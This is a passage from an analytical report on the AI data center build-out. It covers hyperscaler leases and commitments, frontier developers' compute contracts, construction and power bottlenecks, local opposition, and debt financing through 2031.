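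Most of this rent is due after 2031. Oracle's leases begin between its 2027 and 2029 fiscal years and generally run for 15 to 19 years. If a typical lease starts around the end of 2027, lasts 17 years and costs the same each year, Oracle will have paid about a quarter of the $260 billion by the end of 2031. So the lease total overstates what the companies must spend in the next five years. It is better evidence that they will have buildings throughout that time, if the landlords finish them.

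Some newer leases are shorter, but they are harder to leave than they look. AI equipment lasts only four to six years, so hyperscalers have started asking for short first terms with an option to renew. Landlords accept this if the tenant signs a residual value guarantee, like Nvidia's in Ohio, which covers a shortfall in the building's value.

One set of Meta leases, due to begin in 2029, shows how much leaving a data center lease can cost. Meta's initial commitment is about $12.3 billion, but it has also guaranteed that the buildings will be worth $28 billion if it leaves. If they were worth less, Meta would owe the landlords the difference, which would be $8 billion for buildings worth $20 billion. Meta judged a payment "not probable" and recorded no liability. That is reasonable while data centers are scarce, but a fall in demand would make Meta want to leave and also lower the buildings'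 value, making it expensive to do so.

Alphabet has made similar promises on behalf of other companies. By September 30 it had given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for data centers and power equipment, according to Rijo. If a data center's tenant defaults, Alphabet has to pay, but it may then take over the lease and use the building itself or sublet it. Under some conditions it can also make a termination payment to end its obligation early. These promises make it more likely that the buildings will stay in use for AI if the original tenant fails.

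### Amazon's commitments year by year

Amazon publishes a schedule of when its $159.6 billion in payments for property and equipment falls due. The last column compares each year's amount with the $220 billion Amazon expects to spend on capex in 2026.

| Period | Signed commitments | Share of 2026 capex |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2026 | $14.0 billion | 6% |
| 2027 | $63.9 billion | 29% |
| 2028 | $25.2 billion | 11% |
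| 2029 | $25.4 billion | 12% |
| 2030 | $28.9 billion | 13% |
| After 2030 | $2.2 billion | 1% |

Amazon's capex was $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). The company expects it to rise "significantly" again in 2027, according to a Chinese account of its October call (鲍, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Signed contracts therefore cover less than 29% of what Amazon plans to spend in 2027. If Amazon signed no more contracts, its spending on property and equipment would fall by more than two-thirds in 2027 and by almost nine-tenths in 2028.

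But the schedule greatly understates how settled the near future is. Amazon's capex was $75.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If it spends a similar amount in the fourth, the $14.0 billion in the table covers less than a fifth of that spending. Amazon can hardly have left the other four-fifths undecided when the quarter began. Much of it is probably on order under terms that let Amazon cancel easily, but a company with half-finished data centers has little reason to cancel the servers for them.

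Amazon has also made promises to its own customers. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026) puts these at $578 billion on September 30, mostly for cloud services that Amazon has yet to provide. To provide them, Amazon will probably have to buy equipment that it has not yet ordered and that is therefore not in the schedule.

Amazon's commitments drop by 60% from 2027 to 2028 and then stay almost level until 2030. Amazon doesn't say what the payments are for, but a few multi-year supply contracts that end in 2030 would produce this pattern. The long-term memory contracts that chipmakers began signing in 2026 often end around then.

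Alphabet's commitments decline much more slowly. Only $213.4 billion of its $924.4 billion falls due within 12 months, which leaves $711 billion for later. Spread evenly from October 2027 to the end of 2031, that would be about $167 billion a year, close to Alphabet's annual rate of capex in the first nine months of 2026. The true figure is lower, because some energy payments continue until 2054 and the total may include maximum quantities that Alphabet never buys. Even so, Alphabet seems to have committed to far more equipment for 2029 and 2030 than Amazon has. In June it expected to complete most of its supply and content contracts by 2030, but by September the supply agreements ran until 2032.

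Meta falls in between. It owes $45.9 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and $121.4 billion in 2027, and the remaining 63% of its non-cancelable total is due after 2027.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

The two largest independent frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, rent most of their computing power from other companies. The Information has counted at least 14.8 gigawatts and up to $517 billion in Anthropic's contracts. These include a November 2025 promise to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft and an April 2026 promise to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts.

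Together, "at least" and "up to" mean that Anthropic would pay no more than about $35 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI has reportedly agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion for 4.5 gigawatts over about five years, or roughly $13 billion per gigawatt per year. At that price, $35 billion would pay for a gigawatt for less than three years. Cheaper chips may explain part of the difference, and Anthropic may be buying some hardware outright. But some of its gigawatts are probably options, or capacity with no agreed price yet, and should not count towards a floor.

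OpenAI's contracts are harder to separate from its ambitions, because the company has often announced the two together.

| OpenAI's agreement or statement | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion with Oracle over about five years from 2027 | September 2025 | Signed, according to press reports |
| 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems | September 2025 | Letter of intent |
| $250 billion of Microsoft cloud services | October 2025 | Signed |
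| $38 billion with Amazon over seven years | November 2025 | Signed |
| About $1.4 trillion over eight years | November 2025 | Chief executive's total, which mixed contracts and plans |
| Another $100 billion with Amazon over eight years | February 2026 | Signed |
| About $600 billion on computing by 2030 | February 2026 | Target presented to investors |
| 20-year lease in Ohio | August 2026 | Signed, with payment as capacity becomes available |

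The four cloud contracts add up to $688 billion, which is more than OpenAI's February target for its total computing spending by 2030. Enough of the payments may fall after 2030 to explain the difference, or OpenAI may expect to stretch or renegotiate some of the contracts. The signed contracts already account for much of the February target, whereas the $1.4 trillion included a great deal of spending for which OpenAI had not signed contracts.

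However strict its wording, a contract with a developer that has to raise new money every year is weaker than the same contract with Microsoft, because the developer might not be able to pay.

### The same promise on several companies' books

The Oracle contract shows how one data center can be counted in several totals. OpenAI owes Oracle money for future computing, and Oracle reports the same money as a backlog of sales. Oracle leases buildings to deliver that computing and reports the rent as lease commitments, while the landlord reports the same rent as backlog. Oracle or a partner also has to order chips, and the chip designer commits to buying memory and packaging. Adding all of this up would count the cost of the same chips at least three times.

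Backlogs can depend heavily on one customer. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog. Google's backlog of $567.7 billion includes $16.8 billion that Crux AI has agreed to pay. Google owns a minority share of Crux AI, which is a joint venture, so it is in effect paying for a small part of that contract itself.

Each of these contracts is legally separate, however, so a company still owes its supplier if its own customer stops paying. The contracts often differ in length, which leaves the buildings more firmly committed than the demand for them. Oracle's leases generally last 15 to 19 years and OpenAI's reported contract only about five, so Oracle could have to pay rent for more than a decade after OpenAI leaves. Oracle has warned investors about this mismatch, according to Murugaboopathy.

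### What happened when companies wanted out

Companies cut, delayed or rewrote several large AI agreements in 2025 and 2026, and the least binding ones changed the most. Under a letter of intent, Nvidia was to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In February 2026, Nvidia agreed instead to put $30 billion into an ordinary OpenAI funding round. Six months later, Nvidia revived part of the original plan in a more binding form, with a guarantee for the Ohio campus.

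The expansion in Abilene, Texas, was also still under negotiation when OpenAI gave it up in 2026. Bloomberg reported that talks had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. The original campus there, which already had contracts and buildings, went ahead.

Companies that had signed a contract usually changed the terms and kept the deal. The cloud company CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast in November 2025 because a developer was late with a data center. CoreWeave said the customer had accepted a later schedule and the total value of the contract stayed the same. A renegotiation can also add to what a company owes. OpenAI's $250 billion contract with Microsoft was part of a new agreement in which Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

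Microsoft is the clearest case of a company leaving signed leases. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two private operators, using delays in buildings and power supply as grounds. A month later they said it had abandoned projects totaling 2 gigawatts in the United States and Europe over the previous six months. Yet by August 2026 only Meta had disclosed more leases that had not yet started, so the withdrawals are weak evidence of how much Microsoft would eventually build.

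According to TD Cowen, Google and Meta took over some of the capacity that Microsoft gave up. This probably made it easier for Microsoft to leave, since a landlord with another tenant waiting has little reason to sue. There is no comparable case yet from a slump. If several hyperscalers tried to leave at once, there would be few new tenants to replace them, and many of their guarantees could come due together.

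## How many planned data centers will open, and will they have power?

A signed lease commits someone to pay for a data center, but doesn't guarantee that builders will finish on time or that a utility will connect the site. The largest sites due by 2028 are already under construction, and most of them will probably open, some of them months late. Power is harder to get than buildings, and one big turbine maker has already filled more than half of its production slots for 2031. Sites planned for 2030 and 2031 also depend heavily on approval from local governments.

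### Counting data centers from the outside

Companies seldom publish how much of a campus is running, so Epoch AI estimates it from public evidence, using the method described in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI finds candidate sites in company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, then studies each one with satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and sometimes with drone or thermal images. It adds a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. Most sites on the list will need at least 100 megawatts for chips and servers.

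To estimate a site's power, the researchers prefer to multiply the number of chips by the power that each chip's server draws. When they don't know which chips a site has, they look at its cooling equipment, since a building can only run as much hardware as it can cool. This method is less reliable because the real cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on fan speeds. About 80% of the power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1,000 megawatts probably has between about 700 and 1,400.

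Epoch AI's latest count covers 96 sites. Together they can supply 15.1 GW to chips and servers, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other overhead. The count misses many smaller data centers, so the world total is higher. The table shows the five sites with the largest planned capacity, excluding overhead.

| Data center | Operating, November 2026 | Planned | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | Under 473 MW | 2,263 MW | Second quarter of 2028 |
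| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico (Oracle, for OpenAI) | None as of February | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | None as of April | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

SpaceXAI is the successor to Elon Musk's xAI. The Wisconsin figure is an upper limit because the site is not among the five largest in operation, and the fifth largest has 473 MW.

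The five sites are planned to total 9.1 GW, and roughly a quarter of that is running. All five are under construction, so their owners have already spent a lot on them, but most of the capacity due by 2028 doesn't exist yet. The ranking omits the 8 GW campus that OpenAI has leased in Ohio, probably because Epoch AI only includes sites once construction is under way.

### How long it takes to reach a gigawatt

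Epoch AI measures construction time from the first visible land clearing to the day the whole site, including cooling, can draw a gigawatt. Three sites seem to have reached that capacity by November 2026: New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which has 824 MW for chips and servers.

According to Epoch AI's data, New Carlisle had its first chips running by June 2025, Abilene by September and Colossus 2 by October. The three sites therefore took at most 13 to 17 months to grow from first operation to a gigawatt. Colossus 2 first appears in the data in February 2025, with no computing power, and reached a gigawatt at most about 20 months later, which is within the one to three years that Epoch AI allows for a site of that size.

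Other sites will probably take longer, because the first three to reach a gigawatt are among the fastest. Slower projects that started at the same time haven't finished, so they can't be counted yet. The dates are also approximate because they depend on when a satellite passed over or a company filed a permit.

The largest sites may also grow more slowly from here. Since August 2024, the record for computing power at one site has doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, the largest site in January 2028 would have the computing power of about 5.2 million H100 chips. As of June 2026, Epoch AI expected the largest site on that date to be Hyperion, with the equivalent of 3.7 million. To keep up with the trend, a company would have to make up the difference in little more than a year.

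### Are half of the projects late?

In early 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate predicted that 30 to 50% of the large data centers due that year would open late. According to Latitude Media (2026), it had found 140 projects worldwide with at least 16 GW planned for 2026, but only 5 GW was under construction. Since a large data center usually takes more than a year to start running after it receives its permits, Sightline concluded that many of the projects not yet under construction could not open on time. Developers had not disclosed the power source for a quarter of the 140 projects. Of the 110 projects due in 2025, 26% had been late, and developers had planned those before equipment and labor became so scarce.

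Sightline predicted delays, and had counted only nine cancellations. On April 1, Bloomberg used its data for the United States, where about 5 GW of an expected 12 GW was under construction. Within days, other outlets were instead reporting that half of the country's planned data centers had been canceled.

SemiAnalysis, which sells its own data center forecasts, replied in June with *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). The firm argues that Sightline mostly tracks large public announcements, many by inexperienced developers whose projects were never going to open in 2026. It also says that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. In the previous six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves in North America,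 and by less than 5% for sites they rent.

The two firms measured different things, so both can be right. Sightline estimated how many projects would miss their developers' announced dates. SemiAnalysis reported how much its own forecast had changed, and it had already judged many announced dates unrealistic when it made that forecast. For example, a project that SemiAnalysis never expected before 2028 can miss its announced 2026 date without changing the forecast.

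A stable forecast can still be wrong. Knuhtsen and colleagues predicted that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026. They count this as a success, but in June they could only compare it with CoreWeave's own guidance. The data centers that have opened since then provide better evidence. The next table compares what Epoch AI expected in June with what it found in November, in thousands of H100-equivalents.

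| Data center | Expected in June | Found in November |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,100 by July 1 | 1,112 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,000 by November 1 | 1,019 |
| New Carlisle | 820 by June 21 | 818 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 1,000 by October 1 | Under 637 |

Three of the four reached the expected size by November, although some may have done so after the expected date. Prometheus was not in the November top five, and the fifth site had 637,000. Epoch AI had already credited Prometheus with 760,000 in May, so the group probably lowered its estimate, and the shortfall may be weak evidence about Meta's construction. Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma, doubled to 637,000, although the June data listed no expansion there.

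The three successful sites above and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta had about 2.7 times as much computing capacity in November as at the start of the year. If their electricity use grew in proportion, they added about 2 GW for chips and servers. That would be 40% of the 5 GW Sightline had found under construction worldwide, which makes Sightline's figure look too low. So SemiAnalysis seems right that the big, well-funded sites were mostly proceeding. Sightline may still be right about its 140 projects, since most of them are smaller and the year isn't over.

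The length of delays matters more than their frequency in determining what is locked in. In New Jersey, a developer working for the cloud company Nebius planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months. It took 10 or 11, partly because suppliers were late and partly because installing the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer than building the shell. A six-month delay can push a project out of 2027, but it hardly changes what will exist at the end of 2031. Delays of several years are rarer and are usually caused by problems getting power or permits.

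### Joining the grid

A developer that wants grid power first asks the local utility for a connection. The utility studies whether its lines and power plants can handle the extra load, the two sides agree on who pays for upgrades, and then the utility builds them. The wait averages about four years in the United States, but Knuhtsen and colleagues put it at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas.

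Developers often apply in several places at once to see which site gets power and permits first, so the queue for power is a poor guide to how much they will build. Requests from large users in the United States passed 1,000 GW in the first half of 2026, about twice the December 2025 total. In Texas, the grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW in April, although demand there has never exceeded about 85 GW. SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of the Texas requests to be "phantom" demand. The remaining 100 GW or so would still more than double the state's peak demand.

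Texas has tried to shorten the queue with Senate Bill 6, which requires applicants to prove that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept power cuts when the grid is short of electricity. Speculative requests slowed after it passed. Rules like this should help serious projects, because utility engineers will have fewer speculative ones to study.

Once a utility agrees to supply power, the site still needs transformers, which lower the voltage from transmission lines to a level the buildings can use, and switchgear, which controls the current and cuts it off when something fails. Most critical types of this equipment take more than a year to arrive. Suppliers quote three to five years for one small transformer part, a bushing for the mechanism that adjusts the voltage, and a missing bushing can hold up the whole transformer. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi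 Electric have sold their main lines of electrical equipment three to four years ahead.

New factories will not help quickly. Hitachi Energy announced a plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. In the meantime, rich buyers are served first because they can pay in advance to hold a place in the queue. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that hyperscalers now order transformers before construction starts, and that more American buyers are using Chinese suppliers. If a buyer cancels, the manufacturer can offer the slot to the next one, so the equipment will probably be built even if a particular data center is not.

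### The queue for gas turbines

Utilities that connect more data centers need more power plants, and developers that don't want to wait for a grid connection can build their own. Both mostly turn to gas turbines. GE Vernova, which has the largest order book of the three big makers, had 116 GW under contract at the end of June 2026, up from 100 GW three months earlier (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

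Less than half of GE Vernova's 116 GW gas turbine backlog is firm. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) splits it into 53 GW of orders and 63 GW of slot reservations, which customers can still drop. But reservations often become orders, and customers converted 10 GW of them in the second quarter.

Dividing each backlog by yearly output shows how long a maker would need to work through it.

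| Maker | Backlog, mid-2026 | Yearly output | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova, orders and reservations | 116 GW | 24 GW, planned for 2028 | 4.8 years |
| GE Vernova, firm orders only | 53 GW | 24 GW, planned for 2028 | 2.2 years |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 15–16 GW in 2026 | About 4.5 years |

GE Vernova planned to reach an annual rate of 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If it made 20 GW in 2027 and 27 GW in 2029, it would finish its firm orders around the end of 2028 and the rest of its queue in early 2031. But it shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 12 GW. At that rate, the whole queue would last almost ten years.

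The wait for a new customer can differ from these figures. Siemens Energy quotes a wait of about three years (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*), well below the 4.5 years in the table. Some of its customers have probably ordered turbines for delivery after the earliest available date, and the company is adding capacity. Mitsubishi has a smaller backlog of 32 to 35 GW and wants to double its 2024 capacity.

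GE Vernova had booked more than half of its 2031 production by the summer. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors on October 28 that orders and reservations had since declined, according to *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (Martucci, 2026). *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that the company still expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year. Reaching 130 GW would mean adding about 7 GW per quarter in the second half of 2026, compared with more than 16 GW per quarter in the first half.

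The slowdown could mean that demand is weakening, or that fewer buyers want to commit to turbines they will not receive until the 2030s. The second explanation seems more likely for now, since GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. But the slowdown could affect supply in 2031. A BNP Paribas analyst told Utility Dive that GE Vernova's expansion to 30 GW a year depends on firming up future orders.

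Data centers will get only part of this equipment because other buyers are competing for it. Data center operators make up 20% of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas equipment customers. If they received 20% of its output, they would get about 5 GW in 2028. The true share could be higher, because operators may place larger orders than average and utilities buy turbines partly to supply data centers. Siemens Energy's chief executive said in August that data center demand had led many other customers to postpone their decisions.

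Developers have to decide sooner on power for 2031 because of the wait for gas turbines. Without that wait, a developer could order a very large gas plant as late as 2028 or 2029 and have it running by the end of 2031. If the turbines take three years to arrive and another year to install, the developer has to order them by the end of 2027. Customers have already claimed much of GE Vernova's 2031 production. Developers that hold a reservation, or can buy one, have more time.

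### Generating power on site

Sightline found that more than half of the sites due in 2026 planned to use the grid and just 3% planned to use only on-site power, according to Latitude Media. Several of the best-known sites, including Meta's Prometheus, will combine the two.

Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a much stronger shift, with hyperscalers and AI developers giving up on the grid "one by one". Timing may explain part of the difference. Developers chose the power supply for most of the 2026 sites several years ago, when connections were quicker, while SemiAnalysis describes their current choices. The sites that use on-site power also tend to be very large, so their small share of projects makes up a much larger share of gigawatts.

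On-site plants can use smaller turbines derived from aircraft engines, which are easier to install than the huge ones that utilities prefer. GE Vernova sold 61 of these smaller turbines in the second quarter. Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, are another option and cause much less local air pollution. Both need a gas supply, and a site without one may have to wait for a pipeline.

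Batteries can make it easier for a data center to get a grid connection, though they can't replace a power plant. A utility has to be able to meet demand even in the hours of the year when power is scarcest. If a data center can run on stored power during those hours, the utility may be able to connect it without first building as many new lines or plants. Oracle has agreed to provide batteries for the Michigan utility DTE to support Oracle's data center there. Meta chose a more expensive solution in Louisiana, where it pays the utility Entergy to build and run power plants for its campus.

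### How a project in New Mexico lost two years

Stargate New Mexico, the third-largest site in Epoch AI's ranking, shows how these problems can combine. Oracle planned to power it with two separate gas plants, each meant to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the limit above which stricter pollution rules apply. State regulators calculated in December 2025 that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. By March 2026 they had received about 7,155 public comments. They postponed their decision to July and ordered a hearing.

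In April, Oracle withdrew both applications and switched to Bloom Energy fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline. The New Mexico State Land Office had already refused to let it cross state land, and a historic preservation review was missing. In May the federal energy regulator, FERC, began a full review and asked for a route that avoided state land. The pipeline company replied that no such route was workable.

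Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis therefore moved their estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029. On June 10, Oracle still told investors it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027, and in November Epoch AI still expected the whole site to be finished in 2028. Epoch AI's estimate is newer, but SemiAnalysis followed the pipeline's filings in detail, and its later date seems more plausible unless Oracle has found another source of power.

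The main obstacle here was getting permission to cross public land, which Oracle could not buy, even though it could pay for turbines, fuel cells and a pipeline.

### Local opposition and construction bans

Opposition to data centers grew quickly in 2026. The research firm Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, that developers delayed or canceled in the first three months of the year. That is about as much disruption as in all of 2025, according to *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, in 49 states, at the end of March. Residents object to higher electricity bills, water use, air pollution and the change to their surroundings.

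The capacity lost from the 75 projects is hard to estimate. At the $44 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimated in late 2025, their announced $130 billion would buy about 3 GW. But announced values may often leave out the computing hardware, in which case the total would be closer to 9 GW. Some of the delayed projects will open later, and opposition was not the only cause. In Wake County, North Carolina, for example, a developer withdrew a 250 MW project after protests, but cited changes to the zoning rules.

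Some governments have gone further and paused all new projects. These moratoriums usually stop officials from issuing new construction permits for a fixed time while they study the effects.

| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | First statewide ban | Vetoed by the governor, April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Statewide moratorium | Failed by June 2026 |
| Four Indiana counties | Local moratoria | In force by April 2026 |
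| New York | One-year pause on permits for large data centers | Legislation passed by mid-June 2026 |

At least 12 states had moratorium bills by April. If New York's pause took effect over the summer, it would end in the summer of 2027 unless lawmakers extended it.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think opposition changes where data centers are built and delays them by some months, but rarely reduces their number. Maine had less than 5 MW of data centers planned, and the four Indiana counties had none. They argue that opponents mostly stop proposals that have no equipment, grid agreement or opening date. Large companies hold land in several places, so when one town refuses, they can withdraw quietly and build in another.

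This is convincing for 2026 and 2027, since companies already have permits for nearly everything that can open by then. It is much less convincing for 2031, because many of the data centers that will open that year are still early proposals, which opponents are good at stopping. SemiAnalysis itself expects early projects to open in 2028 or later, so a forecast for the end of 2026 would not show the effect of the 2026 protests.

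Local politics is therefore probably the least settled part of the physical build-out. Chip and turbine factories take years to expand, and their customers have paid deposits they would lose by leaving. But a legislature can block future projects in a single session, and no earlier payment protects them. Public opinion has also moved against the industry. A Heatmap Pro poll in June found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centers near their homes. Opposition comes from both parties, so a change of government in a state may not end it.

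The best counterargument is that developers have many more sites than they need. If nine-tenths of the terawatt in the American queue were never built, the remaining 100 GW would still be about five times the capacity of all the sites Epoch AI tracks. Bans in a few states could not stop growth on that scale unless they spread to the states with the most power and existing sites, so far mainly Texas, Ohio and Virginia. Those three have 28 of the 96 sites Epoch AI tracks.

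By early 2026, lawmakers or local officials had proposed data center moratoria in Ohio, Virginia and Louisiana, where Meta is building Hyperion, according to Latitude Media. A ban on new permits would probably spare the buildings already under construction there but could block later expansions. Miquel Vila, the lead researcher at Data Center Watch, says opponents are likely to file more lawsuits. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can delay a project past a deadline in its power or pipeline contract.

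Developers have to request most grid connections for 2031 by the end of 2027. State legislatures will therefore have the most influence over those data centers in their 2027 sessions, before companies have signed grid agreements and ordered equipment.

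## Could a financial downturn undo the build-out?

A shortage of money could stop many data centers at once, whereas protests and missing pipelines stop them one at a time. Until recently the largest companies paid for AI mostly out of their own earnings, but in 2026 they came to depend on lenders and shareholders as well. A crash would probably leave nearly all finished data centers in use. It would mostly cut capacity that companies have not yet ordered, including much of what is planned for 2029 to 2031.

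### Where the money comes from

A company's operating cash flow is what it takes in from customers minus its running costs. Its free cash flow is what remains after capex. The hyperscalers had plenty of both for years, and they seem to have paid for much of the first $500–600 billion of AI investment from retained earnings, according to the Dallas Fed.

In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together spent $556.9 billion on capex and generated $542.9 billion in operating cash flow, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). Capex had never exceeded operating cash flow in records going back to 2011. Epoch AI had projected that this would happen around the third quarter of 2026, based on growth curves fitted to the companies' quarterly accounts from mid-2023 to early 2026. Over that period, operating cash flow grew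 about 23% a year and capex about 70%.

The table combines figures from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, Ehsan and 张. The companies define capex slightly differently, and Amazon's figure includes equipment it obtained through finance leases, which work much like buying on credit.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow, same quarter | Planned capex, all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
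| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $39.4 billion | +$18.6 billion | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative sooner than Epoch AI had projected from the companies' past trends, which pointed to early 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. A $5.2 billion EU fine and a growing stock of TPUs for sale explain part of Alphabet's shortfall, but its free cash flow had already been negative in the second quarter.

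The companies have filled the gap partly at their shareholders' expense. The five cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion in nine months. Alphabet also raised $85 billion by selling new shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Meta is creating a class of shares that it could sell without weakening Zuckerberg's control (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

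Most of the rest is debt. Borrowers around the world had issued $599 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by late November, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that a Federal Reserve measure with different coverage had already passed $680 billion by October. Amazon alone had sold about $99 billion of bonds and Alphabet about $80 billion, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) by Brill, who manages bond funds at Invesco. Even Microsoft, which could still pay for its capex from operations, sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first in US dollars since 2017.

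Leases keep another part of the cost out of these figures, because the landlord borrows the money to build and the tenant only pays rent. The Bank of England estimated the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, counting leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

### Forecasts for 2027

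In October 2026 the research firm TrendForce forecast that the combined capex of nine technology companies would reach $957 billion in 2026, up 106% from 2025, and exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The nine are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. These forecasts have risen quickly. In May, TrendForce (2026) had expected $830 billion for 2026, and in August about $1.3 trillion for 2027.

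Higher spending does not always buy more computing power. TrendForce attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned spending to rising component costs. The 2027 figure is also a forecast, and signed contracts cover only part of it.

Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach its lowest point, about −$200 billion, in 2027 and to become positive again by 2029. According to 张, the rating agency S&P expects a similar recovery for six companies, including SpaceX. If they are right, the build-out will depend on lenders and shareholders most heavily in 2027 and 2028.

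### Does AI earn enough to pay for this?

OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). OpenAI accounted for just over $40 billion and Anthropic for about $65 billion. These two figures are not quite comparable, because when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share.

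Their combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, then took about four months to double again. You and Bye see this as a possible slowdown, but warn that the dates and figures are too uncertain to take it literally.

A rough calculation shows how much growth the build-out needs. Alphabet put about 65% of its latest infrastructure spending into servers and network equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and 35% into data centers, which last seven to 40 years. If all nine companies in TrendForce's forecast divide their capital spending this way and the buildings last 20 years on average, the equipment and buildings bought in 2026 would lose about $120 billion of value a year, and those bought in 2027 would lose another $190 billion a year.

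Together that is about $310 billion a year, before anyone pays for electricity, staff or interest. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in revenue in June 2026. If this revenue triples in a year, it will easily cover the loss in value. If it grows by 50% a year, it will reach about $390 billion in mid-2028, which would leave little for the other costs. The comparison is somewhat too harsh, because the companies also use the hardware for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, and some of Amazon's capex goes into warehouses. But investors watch revenue growth closely because current revenue would not justify the purchases planned for 2027.

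### How Anthropic financed computing power it could not afford

Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centers in November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how others then raised almost all of the money. The study treats the case as a test of whether investors will lend against an AI company's future growth, because investors arranged much of the financing before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly.

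The larger part pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Investors led by the fund manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company set up only for this deal. That company buys the racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the debt from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Broadcom also covers most of what the protected lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. It earns money from every TPU system, so it gains from the deal its guarantee makes possible.

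| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Backed by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The B lenders receive 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. Broadcom's guarantee can account for at most that difference, because the A2 lenders are also repaid first.

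A second set of loans, about $15.2 billion, pays for data centers at five sites with 1.43 GW of power for chips and servers. The cloud company Fluidstack rents them and supplies Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack fails to pay. The debt at one site, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75% interest, so lenders evidently see some risk despite Google's support.

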